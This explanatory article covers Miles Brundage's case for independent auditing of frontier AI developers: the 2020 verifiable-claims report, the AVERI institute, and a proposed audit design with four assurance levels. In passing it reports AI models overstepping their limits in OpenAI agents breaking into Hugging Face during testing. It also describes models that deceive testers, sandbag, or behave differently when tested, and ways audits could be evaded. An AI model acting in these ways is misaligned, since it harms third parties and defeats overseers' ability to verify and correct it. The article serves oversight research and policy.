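# Miles Brundage's case for independent auditing of frontier AI companies

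## From the 2020 report on verifiable claims to an auditing institute

Miles Brundage is an AI policy researcher and the executive director of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American nonprofit. He argues that independent outsiders with access to confidential information should check whether the most capable AI systems are safe and secure, instead of leaving that judgment to the companies alone. According to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he worked at the US Department of Energy's advanced research agency and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute before joining OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. He spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he led policy research and finally served as senior adviser on "AGI readiness". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most of the intellectual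 work people do.

He also writes regularly on Substack, a newsletter platform, where he speaks only for himself. But dozens of people signed each of the two long papers behind his case, one from 2020 and one from 2026, and each paper carries a notice that most signatories need not agree with everything in it.

### What the words mean

The terms used here come from the later paper, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). It defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that perform no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests. A system therefore leaves the category once it falls more than a year behind. A developer is a company that trains such systems or significantly extends what they can do, which excludes a company that only builds a product on someone else's model. *Frontier AI Auditing* concentrates on models whose weights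 (the learned numbers that make up the model) stay secret, because models that anyone can download raise different problems.

They use "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim or commitment is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. "Evaluation" means measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and "assessment" covers either or both. A frontier AI audit is a demanding kind of assessment in which someone other than the developer uses deep and secure access to non-public information to verify the developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards.

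Financial auditing is the closest everyday comparison. Managers state the year's revenue. An outside accountant examines ledgers and bank records that shareholders never see, checks the figure (verification), judges the bookkeeping against accounting standards (evaluation), and publishes an opinion that shareholders can rely on without reading the ledgers. The comparison is imperfect because standards for frontier AI are newer and less settled than those for accounting.

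### The 2020 report

In April 2020, while Brundage was at OpenAI, he and 58 co-authors from some thirty institutions published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a report that grew out of a workshop held a year earlier. Brundage was one of five lead authors who contributed equally, and ten of the 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation. The report began from dissatisfaction with ethics principles. More than 80 AI organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published some, but the principles were not binding, and outsiders had no good way to check whether a company was following its own. The report noted that people boarding an aeroplane trust the laws, norms and institutions surrounding the manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety.

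Brundage and his co-authors proposed verifiable claims as the remedy, defining them as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can make more or less likely. "We put safety first" fails that test because nothing could show it to be false. A company would pass if it said that an outside team spent three weeks before release trying to make a system write malicious software, and succeeded in one attempt in fifty, because someone with the right access could check the records or repeat the exercise. Brundage and his co-authors wanted enough evidence to judge whether a claim was likely, not mathematical proof, and they conceded that some important claims could never meet even that standard.

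They then described ten mechanisms for producing such evidence, in three groups:

- **Institutional:** third-party auditing; red team exercises, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would; bounties for people who find biases and safety flaws; and the sharing of information about AI incidents.
- **Software:** audit trails, which are records of how a system came to be built and used; interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model; and machine learning methods that protect personal data.
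- **Hardware:** security features in the chips themselves; precise measurement of the computing power a project uses; and computing support for academics, so that people outside industry can test industry's claims.

Auditing came first on the list. The authors acknowledged that a developer has good reasons for secrecy, since it may need to protect trade secrets and personal information or keep others from misusing its systems. But it can also use these reasons as an excuse to evade scrutiny. An auditor can examine the private material under secure conditions and report publicly whether it supports the company's claims, without revealing the material itself. The authors suggested that an auditor might examine, among other things, the level of privacy protection, the extent and methods of safety testing, and the sources of a system's data and labour.

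The 2020 report left open who would do the auditing. It sketched four arrangements: an independent body with government-backed powers to police and punish; several agencies working entirely within government; one or more private expert organisations; and internal auditors whose company discloses some of what they find. The last falls outside the report's own definition of third-party auditing, which requires an outside auditor. The report treated private auditing as a complement to government regulation, not a replacement for it.

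For all the space they gave the subject, their recommendation was modest. They told developers to run red team exercises, pilot bounties and share incidents. For auditing they asked only that a coalition of interested parties set up a task force to research how to conduct and fund it. The caution was reasonable, because the missing pieces were large:

- **Access.** Nobody had worked out how auditors should handle a company's proprietary data, and the authors handed the question to the task force.
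- **Funding.** Somebody has to pay, whether the audited companies, the industry's large firms or taxpayers. One idea was a "regulatory market", in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to design and carry out the oversight.
- **Standards.** No established techniques existed for auditing AI. The authors pointed to engineering fields where a safety failure kills people, in which practitioners already set out a top-level claim, the arguments for it and the evidence beneath. They doubted that licensing auditors was feasible in so varied a field.

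The report relied on accountability to government and civil society, and on reputation, to keep auditors honest, noting that firms seeking a financial audit prefer a credible auditor. Brundage has since moved towards firmer oversight. In his 2026 writing, he looks to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created to inspect auditors after Enron and similar accounting scandals.

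### Why competitors come into it

Brundage, Avin and colleagues wanted their mechanisms to build trust between a company and its customers, and also to help a developer verify that its rivals will follow best practices and not cut corners to gain an advantage. Careful testing takes time and money. A developer that cannot see inside its competitors has to guess whether they are testing carefully, and if it guesses that they are not, its own caution looks like a competitive disadvantage. If several developers reason this way at once, each may do less than it would have chosen had it known what the others were doing. Credible evidence about everyone's practices removes the guesswork and some of the pressure to cut corners.

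Brundage repeated this idea when he left OpenAI and again when he launched AVERI, so it is fair to say it connects all three. Evidence helps when developers wrongly suspect one another of skipping tests. When a rival really is skipping them, an honest audit confirms the suspicion and may increase the competitive pressure, unless a regulator, customer or insurer penalizes the rival. The 2020 report recognized this problem, at least in outline. It said in a footnote that verifying claims would be insufficient on its own, and that governments and standards bodies would have to align developers' incentives with the public interest. Audits also show what a company has already done, while its competitors worry about what it will do next.

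### Leaving OpenAI

Brundage announced his departure in October 2024. He gave three reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* and said he found them hard to rank.

Brundage's first reason for leaving OpenAI was that he struggled to publish on everything he thought important, because the company had become so prominent and so many people reviewed its output from so many angles. He also lacked the time for some of the research. He wrote that some limits are reasonable in industry, and he had helped draft several versions of OpenAI's own policy, but for him "the constraints have become too much." The second reason was bias. It is hard to judge people impartially while working beside them every day, and he thought outsiders were right to question policy ideas from people with a financial stake. Third, he had largely finished what he came to do. He had told the executives and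 the board where he saw gaps in the company's preparations for AGI, and he believed he could do more about the world's preparations from outside. In his view, neither the world nor any frontier lab was ready.

Fortune (2024) compared Brundage's complaint about publishing to an earlier dispute, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rebuked the board member Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. Toner had also signed the 2020 report. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because Toner was a director rather than an employee, and Brundage described a general narrowing of what could be published, not the suppression of a particular paper. When Brundage left, OpenAI disbanded his team, moving its economists under a new chief economist and the remaining staff to other groups.

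Brundage planned to start or join a nonprofit, and named six subjects for it: measuring and forecasting AI progress, regulating the safety and security of frontier AI, the economic effects of AI, speeding up its beneficial uses, governing computing power, and what he called "AI grand strategy". Auditing was not one of the six. He came closest to it under regulation, where he wrote that he wanted to understand how companies could credibly demonstrate safety without giving away valuable or dangerous intellectual property. The 2020 report had addressed nearly the same problem.

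OpenAI offered the new venture money, early access to models, and API credits, and promised not to review its publications. Brundage had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

### AVERI

The nonprofit became AVERI, which Brundage co-founded in 2025 and launched publicly on 15 January 2026, alongside the long paper on auditing. Seven of that paper's 48 authors had also signed the 2020 report. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described the institute as a think tank trying to make third-party auditing of frontier AI "effective and universal". It works on standards for audits, on tools that would make audits cheaper and more secure, and on public and private policies that might lead companies to accept audits.

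AVERI does not intend to become the industry's auditor. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that Brundage expected existing accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to take on that work. AVERI does run pilots, though, to show that a given kind of audit is possible. In August 2026 AVERI's Carly Tryens reported on one that tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI and Google first approved the code. The test questions and the model's weights then went in encrypted form into an enclave, a sealed computing environment, at Google. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. Google received a confidential report, and AVERI published no safety score. The 2020 report had recommended work on secure enclaves for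 machine learning, so the pilot combined two of its ten mechanisms. But it tested only a single model's answers, which is far less than the audit of a company that AVERI has in view.

At launch the institute consisted of Brundage and six colleagues, with five outside advisers. Kahn reported that it had raised $7.5 million toward a target of $13 million, which would cover 14 staff and two years of operations. Paskov, who co-wrote the 2026 paper while at an Oxford research group, has since joined; MATS's *Patricia Paskov* lists her as AVERI's director of standards.

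### Who pays for AVERI

Because AVERI's argument concerns conflicts of interest, readers may ask about its own. Brundage named the donors as Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving, Geoff Ralston (a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator), Craig Falls, Good Forever Foundation, Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company, along with several current or former non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab had offered API credits. *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), TBPN Digest's automated summary of an interview two weeks later, puts the number of developers giving credits at six and adds that AVERI avoids taking cash from them.

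Brundage answers the obvious worry about donor influence in one sentence: "No donor makes up a majority of our funding." That rules out AVERI being one backer's project under another name. But AVERI could still find it very hard to offend a donor who supplies a large minority of its budget, and Brundage's list of donors gives no amounts. Having no majority donor also doesn't help if several donors want the same thing.

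The AI Underwriting Company, one of AVERI's donors, sells insurance against AI failures. It loses money if audits flatter the companies it insures, so it has a reason to want them accurate. It also writes its own standards, and Brundage told Kahn that it values auditing as a check on compliance with them. Two of its staff co-wrote the 2026 paper, which recommends that governments require the frontier developers they buy from to carry explicit insurance for AI risks. An insurer would profit from that. This doesn't make the recommendation wrong, and any bias would favour more auditing and more insurance rather than leniency. But readers weighing AVERI's advice on insurance should know that an insurer helped to pay for it. Fathom, another donor, employs Bri Treece, who co-wrote the paper and advises AVERI.

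Brundage told Kahn that the employees who donated "would love to see more accountability", and they are probably sincere, since they gave their own money to have their employers inspected. But their livelihoods depend on those companies, and outsiders cannot judge how much this matters because Brundage has not published their names.

The credits may matter more than their cash value suggests. AVERI needs models to build and test auditing tools, and it cannot run a pilot unless a developer agrees to take part. Google's AI division was among those offering credits, and Google was also the subject of the August test and received its confidential findings. There is no sign that this relationship softened the assessment, but outsiders cannot tell because no score was published. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues ask auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe a cooling-off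 period when they move between industry and auditing. AVERI can say that it is a think tank and that those rules are for auditors, but that is harder to argue now that it has started grading a developer's model.

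## Why Brundage says companies' safety claims need outside checks

In *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, published in June 2025, seven months before AVERI's public launch, Brundage wrote that governing frontier AI requires three things. Standards define what counts as safe and secure enough, much as limits on contaminants do for food. Incentives give developers a reason to meet those standards. Evidence lets everyone else, including competitors, see whether developers meet them.

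Standards, incentives and evidence each depend on the other two. An inspector without a standard has nothing to measure a company against, and a company that fails an inspection without penalty can carry on as before. Fines do little if nobody can tell who broke the rule. Brundage preferred a US federal law that fines violators and encourages companies to report their mistakes honestly, though he thought people could accept the framework and favour other incentives. He used the European Union's AI Act as an example. Its fines supply the incentive and its code of practice supplies the standards, but people were still arguing over the evidence, including the role of outside assessors.

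Auditing belongs under evidence. An audit doesn't set the bar, and it doesn't punish anyone for missing it.

### What publication leaves out

Brundage listed three kinds of evidence for a company's safety claims. A company can be transparent by publishing facts that outsiders can check, such as its score on a public safety benchmark. It can submit to external assessment, which ranges from testing the public product to reading training data and internal documents. And it can protect whistleblowers, so that if staff raise no concerns, outsiders can treat that as some evidence that the claims are true.

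Transparency can't cover facts that have to stay secret, and Brundage and colleagues gave four reasons in 2026 to expect more such facts. Developers may keep dangerous systems for themselves or for selected customers. They may withhold details that would help criminals, as they already do with some chemical, biological and nuclear risks. As systems grow more complex, it becomes harder to tell from a final answer how the system produced it. More capable systems may also deceive testers or underperform on purpose. Even when a company publishes a test result, readers often can't tell exactly how it ran the test or whether it softened the finding.

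If a developer says that its filters stop nearly all requests for help with a biological weapon, it can't prove this publicly without releasing the requests that got through, which would teach others how to evade the filters. An outside assessor could read them in confidence and report only the failure rate. But the assessor depends on what the company hands over, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, reported that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. If someone had removed the worst cases from the records, an employee might know, and legal protection would make that employee more likely to speak. However, Brundage thought employees' silence could be reassuring only about flagrant violations, and employees cannot report a flaw that none of them has noticed.

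Brundage and colleagues gave two reasons not to rely on a company's own testers alone, even though those testers have all the access they need. First, developers do not fully understand the risks their systems pose to the outside world, and close-knit teams can talk themselves out of their doubts. Second, developers also want speed and market share, which can put pressure on safety staff to narrow a test or approve a release early. Better intentions would ease this pressure, but developers could still misjudge the risks.

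Most of the evaluations that developers cite are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping study, traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour and risks. It classed 68% of the evaluations as internal. Some of the outside evaluators took money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

### From the system to the company

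Most debate about AI safety concerns particular systems. In *Why We Need to Think Bigger in AI Policy (Literally)*, published in May 2025, Brundage argued that people should ask much more often whether a company as a whole is creating catastrophic risks. The focus of AI policy had already widened once, from the model (the neural network itself) to the system, which adds filters, tools and limits on user accounts. Brundage gave six reasons for widening it again to include the whole company.

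Security is one reason to examine the company as well as its models. Developers could often argue that a system was safe because it wasn't capable enough to do much harm, but Brundage expected that argument to fail soon. After that, safety depends on the safeguards around the model, which a thief who copies the weights can remove. Preventing theft depends partly on how quickly the company patches its software and whether staff can open work accounts on their own phones. Testing the model wouldn't show how careful the company is about security.

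Misuse also depends on facts outside the system. An AI model might receive many requests to find vulnerabilities in an open-source software library. The requests could come from the library's maintainers, looking for bugs to fix, or from a government agency, looking for ways to attack, and the model's answers could be identical. To tell the two apart, a company needs staff who investigate accounts and who sometimes ask a government whether to shut down a fraud network or keep watching it. Brundage conceded that one could call this a question about the platform, but it is still not a property of the model.

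His next reason is that outside assessors are scarce and policies change more slowly than products. By his count in May 2025, no leading developer had publicly updated its safety policy more than four times, while each had launched more than four systems in the same period and often changed them repeatedly. An assessor who checks whether a company follows its policy learns something about all its products.

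*Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper to which Brundage contributed, explores how an outsider could make that check. It covers who might do the review, what they could look at and how much they could publish, with options from minimalist to comprehensive. It also acknowledges that reviews cost money, create security risks and can hurt a company's reputation. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute that such a review might have settled. OpenAI was accused of breaking its own safety framework and responded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Two critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. Adler isn't a neutral referee either, because he co-wrote the 2026 auditing paper. No independent body existed to decide the matter.

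A company can also pass a compliance review by weakening its policy. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (Iowa Public Radio, July 2026) reported on an outside review which found that leading developers had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Policies are convenient to check because they change slowly, but somebody also has to track whether the changes make them weaker or stronger.

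Brundage's fourth reason is internal deployment. Outside testers tend to arrive when a launch is near, but a developer may never launch its best system. It might instead use the system to research the next generation or to train smaller ones for sale. Brundage thought this could be responsible or irresponsible, depending on the company's safety practices and whether it kept outside experts and officials informed. Outsiders who wait for a launch are unlikely to ask about either.

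The fifth reason is deception. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they ran. Brundage used the name "the Volkswagen problem" for the risk that testers are not examining the real system. More tests on what the company supplies can't settle whether it is the real system. Inspectors also have to look at the circumstances, for instance by asking whether trucks left a nuclear site just before an inspection or whether managers pressed engineers to meet an impossible schedule. Brundage thought it was often reasonable to take companies at their word, but not when the stakes and the mistrust are both high, as between two militaries. He was still discussing the problem in an April 2026 interview for *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026).

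He went too far in saying that only organisation-level checks can address it. Outside researchers first exposed Volkswagen's discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, without seeing the company's files. Testers could likewise buy an AI product anonymously and compare it with the version the developer gave them. They could not do this with a system that the company uses only internally, so Brundage's argument is stronger there. An AI model may also behave differently under test without anyone at the company intending it, a problem that Volkswagen's inspectors did not face and that interviews and emails would not reveal.

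Finally, Brundage argued that "system" no longer refers to a definite thing. When OpenAI announced its o3 model, it reported different test results depending on how much computing power was used to run the model. It first deployed o3 inside Deep Research, a research agent with its own name and system card. If OpenAI later gave that agent far more computing power and sold it as "Deep Research Max", a product Brundage invented for the example, calling it the same system or a new one would be arbitrary. A company is easier to identify because it has a headquarters and an organisation chart.

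This makes it easier to say who is responsible, but an auditor would still have to record which version of o3 they tested and with how much computing power. Brundage accepted that assessors must keep examining systems. The 2026 paper uses the term "abstraction error" for drawing a conclusion about the whole company from a sound finding about one part.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was measuring their hacking ability. The break-in illustrates Brundage's point about internal deployment, though he wrote his post fourteen months earlier.

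The Hugging Face incident fits Brundage's case for outside checks in several respects. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a highly capable research model that the company kept for internal use. A review triggered only by a product launch would not have started. OpenAI also ran the evaluation without the filters that keep its products from high-risk hacking, so someone testing only a public product would have seen a more restrained system. The Institute for Law and AI pointed out that the models harmed an uninvolved third party before OpenAI had finished its internal testing.

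Toner (2026), the former OpenAI director, reached a conclusion close to Brundage's. She compared AI developers to chemical plants and laboratories that handle deadly pathogens, which face oversight of their internal operations as well as their products. But Toner noted that one of the two models behind the hack was OpenAI's most advanced public model, so outsiders could already examine part of the problem. OpenAI was also testing the models, whereas Brundage worried mainly about companies using unreleased models in their work. The hack is better evidence that serious harm can occur without a launch than that companies are using their best systems recklessly.

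Jackson and Ford (2026) reported in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI missed several chances to spot the activity, beginning in late May, when an internal team noticed an early instance. An auditor reviewing how the company handles such warnings might have asked what happened to that one, though nobody can know whether this would have been enough to prevent the incident.

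The outsiders who did investigate came afterwards. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, and the third works for Redwood Research, a safety organisation. They studied how the agents behaved between 26 June and 13 July. The missed warning in May came before that period and raises a question about the company more than about its agents.

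### Whether AI is a "normal technology"

When he launched AVERI, Brundage argued that people can support auditing even if they disagree about AI's dangers. If AI is a normal technology like electricity or the Internet, outside checks are normal too, since industries grew up to make electrical products safe and to keep thieves from stealing card details online. The need for outside checks is greater if AI is more dangerous than those technologies.

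To illustrate the shortfall, Brundage informally asked several AI systems to devise ways of scoring how much outside scrutiny different technologies receive. He also asked them to estimate how the scores had changed over time and how many people each technology's worst incident had killed. AI scored far below technologies that could kill far fewer people in a single incident. Scrutiny of other technologies usually jumped after a deadly accident or rose slowly over decades, while scrutiny of AI grew from almost none to some within about ten years.

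Brundage thought these broad conclusions held when the scoring method changed, but told readers not to take the details "too seriously". He noted that a technology could get the top score only if governments approved it before deployment, which he thought would rarely or never suit AI. The numbers are also estimates by language models, and several models may agree only because they learned from similar texts. The exercise is a reasonable starting point for research, but it is poor evidence by itself.

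The "normal technology" argument justifies some outside scrutiny but gives much less guidance on how deep it should go. Someone who thinks of AI as another kind of electricity might be satisfied if an independent laboratory tested the finished product, as it would test a kettle, and perhaps if someone checked how the company protects customers' data. That person has little reason to pay for inspectors who interview staff and trace computing power to rule out deception. Stolen weights, secret internal systems and deceptive developers are much more worrying if AI could cause a catastrophe. Brundage's appeal to common ground therefore wins support for a shallower audit than the ones he most wants. Brundage and colleagues partly allow for this by saying that audits cost more when they provide more confidence, and by proposing different levels of assurance for different circumstances.

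Industry statements show similar differences. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a developers' association, supported outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards. In May 2026 OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) backed independent evaluations of models, which cover less than an audit of the company would.

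By September some leaders had gone further. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reported that OpenAI supported a bill in the US House of Representatives to embed outside evaluators in developers' work, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted such evaluators to have "employee-like access". The article also described talks between Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body with a much narrower job, testing models before deployment. That month GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that evaluators continuously examine how developers monitor and restrict the agents they use internally. Four of its eight authors had also signed the 2026 auditing paper, so it adds more detail to Brundage's case than independent support. Companies have moved towards deeper access, but growing alarm about AI may explain the change better than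 any agreement that AI is normal.

### Whether outside checks change conduct

An accurate audit improves safety only if somebody acts on it. Brundage and colleagues point to the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that both found safety problems in models, which developers fixed before release. The paper also suggests that developers may prepare more carefully when they expect an outsider to look. These few cases show that outside checks can work, but not how often they do.

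Stephen Casper and three co-authors tried to measure this in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in November 2026. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

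Of those, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk, and for 154 of them (86%) the authors found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case led to binding action.

The study counted a response only if the company publicly documented a specific remedy, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and explicitly credited the finding. It therefore excluded fixes that companies announced without saying who had found the problem, as well as fixes they never announced, and it could easily have missed some confidential repairs made before release. Companies did not necessarily ignore the 86% of serious problems that had no counted response. The result is still bad for anyone who wants verifiable safety, because customers cannot rely on a repair that nobody outside the company can confirm.

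The study also covers weaker checks than the ones Brundage proposes. Brundage and colleagues hold that even the best current assessments lack features standard in established industries, so the low response rate doesn't show whether full audits would fare better. Deeper access might not help, since a company can disregard a well-informed report too. Casper, who also co-wrote the 2026 auditing paper, and the other Belfer Center authors recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and checking the repairs.

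Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American civil liberties group, demands much the same thing. She told Rubio-Licht in September 2026 that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wanted measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, mandatory fixes and a clear division of responsibility. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) repeated her objection in November.

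Bogen calls outside evaluation a critical piece of the puzzle, and Brundage's framework already includes standards and incentives, so the two disagree less than the word "objection" suggests. Her criticism applies more strongly to a policy that only requires audits, because a developer could receive a damning report, keep it confidential and release the model anyway.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. There is some reason to take that seriously, because the 2026 auditing paper tells developers that an audit might serve as evidence on their behalf in court. If a company could use a favourable audit that way without having to fix the problems an unfavourable one found, auditing would lower its legal risk without making the public safer.

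## How an audit would work and how much it could establish

A favourable audit could mislead a court or a customer even if all its findings were true, because the auditor might have examined the wrong part of the company. Brundage and colleagues designed the audits proposed in their 2026 paper largely to address this risk.

### What the auditor examines

Brundage and his co-authors want auditors to cover four kinds of risk. Intentional misuse includes a criminal using a model to write malicious software. Unintended behaviour includes an agent deleting files that its user needed. Information security covers the theft of model weights or customer data. "Emergent social phenomena" covers harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Brundage's team compared the list with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database. It covered all of them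 except incidents that did not involve frontier AI or did not cause very significant harm. They left out slower changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise, which are hard to trace to one company's decisions.

Emotional dependence and similar harms may be the hardest to audit because auditors have few standards to check companies against. According to the paper's comparison, California's and New York's frontier AI laws omit these harms, and the EU's code of practice covers them only partly.

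For each risk, the auditor looks at AI systems, computing hardware and governance. The systems include internal and unreleased ones. The auditor checks the hardware because chips with no declared use might be training an undisclosed model. Governance covers who can approve a release and what happens when an employee raises a warning. Interviews may reveal that staff routinely skip a step the written policy requires.

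An auditor who leaves something out risks an abstraction error, and Brundage and colleagues describe four kinds:

- Portfolio blindness: the auditor finds the public chatbot well guarded, while employees use an internal model with fewer filters and wider permissions.
- Configuration drift: the auditor tests an assistant in March, and in April the company lets it run code.
- Safe components in an unsafe assembly: a model refuses to write an attack program, but an agent splits the job into harmless-looking pieces and puts the results together.
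- Boundary mismatch: the company protects its public service well but keeps the weights on a poorly defended research server.

Even an audit of the whole company in March would still be out of date by April because configurations change, so the proposal adds continuous monitoring.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer claims that its coding agent won't help outsiders break into computer networks. The auditor and the company first agree on a contract that states which risks the audit covers, what it excludes and how much assurance it aims to give. The auditor writes down the tests and the criteria for success before seeing any results, which makes it harder to change the criteria later to suit the results. The auditor keeps the right to widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up.

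The company then opens its systems and records. If it refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. The auditor attacks the agent with and without its filters, repeats some of the company's own tests, reads the records of the release decision and interviews the people who made it. The auditor also checks that the agent being tested is the one customers use, which partly addresses the Volkswagen problem.

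Before finalising the report, the auditor shows the company a draft. The company might point out, for example, that a failed test used a filter it had already replaced. The auditor can correct the error, but records the company's response so that readers of the full report can see what the company disputed. An arbitrator settles any disagreements that the two sides cannot resolve themselves.

The company's board, senior executives and in some cases a regulator receive the full report. It gives the audit's scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The public gets a summary, which the auditor attests is fair. Companies may fix problems before publication, which is good for safety, but readers of the summary may not learn how many problems the auditor originally found.

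If the company later lets the agent browse the live internet, the conclusion about network attacks may no longer hold, because the auditor tested a different system. Under what the authors call live certification, such a change would suspend or downgrade the result until someone had reviewed the change. They suggest checking safety culture once or twice a year, reviewing training runs and releases as they happen, and monitoring the product's behaviour automatically and continuously. But they acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change must be to trigger a new review. If the threshold is too low, auditors will spend their time on trivial updates, and if it is too high, certificates will stay in force after the systems have changed substantially.

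### Access and secrecy

An auditor with black-box access sends inputs to a model and reads the outputs, much as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a view of some of the model's internals, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access includes the weights and the model's internal calculations. If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, a black-box auditor sees only the refusal. A gray-box auditor can check whether the model's reasoning included a reference to being tested, and a white-box auditor can look for signs that the model still contains the dangerous knowledge.

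Brundage and colleagues don't separate black-box and gray-box access cleanly. They class written reasoning as gray-box material, but would give it to auditors at their lowest level of assurance, where they otherwise describe the access as black-box.

Even with white-box access, an auditor learns little about how a company makes decisions. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Scientific American, September 2026), Krywko quoted Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo said that a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

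The company has to keep its weights and research from leaking, and the auditor has to hide the test questions, or the company could train its model to pass. Auditors can take simple precautions, such as working on the company's premises, using laptops that it monitors, and dividing the material so that no one person sees everything. MLCommons, an industry consortium, holds questions in reserve for its AILuminate safety benchmark so that it can rotate them.

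Secure enclaves, such as the one in AVERI's August pilot with Google, can protect both sides. According to MINT Research, three Google DeepMind employees expected the secrecy of the test questions to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for evaluations by governments. An earlier trial involving Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only small systems that were not in production. Brundage and colleagues also hope to use zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method that would let a company prove a fact about its model without revealing anything else about it. These proofs still take too much computing power to use at scale.

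### Four levels of assurance

Giving auditors more access costs more and exposes more secrets, so Brundage and his coauthors propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The costs below are their estimates, made "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
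|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a system; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Already achievable |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of logs; computing records; staff from several departments | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
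| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; full computing records; authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs, if the computing records are good enough | Sabotaged monitoring; collusion between several parties; tampered hardware supplies | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly early 2027 with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams; tamper-evident logs; short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain; possibly late 2027 with prompt investment |

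AAL-1 is so modest that some other industries would not call it an audit, as Brundage and his coauthors acknowledge. They give one cost figure for the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4. But AAL-4 adds rival audit teams, surprise inspections and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering, and it is hard to believe that the two would cost about the same.

### One claim at four levels

A company might say that it has disclosed all its large training runs. "Large" would need a numerical threshold, such as five million chip-hours, where one chip-hour is one chip working for an hour.

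At AAL-1, the auditor receives signed statements about training and can test the models the company has declared. Testing those models reveals almost nothing about a model the company has hidden. The auditor might notice a contradiction, such as a large team on the organisation chart with no declared project, but otherwise has to trust the company's statements.

An AAL-2 auditor can check a company's statements against evidence by reading a sample of training logs, reviewing how the company allocated its chips, and asking engineers what they worked on. If the records for one week in June show thousands of chips assigned to a project that nobody can explain, the auditor has found a possible hidden training run. But a run in July would not appear in those records, so the auditor still has to assume that the sample is representative. The auditor also has to assume that nobody has falsified the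 records.

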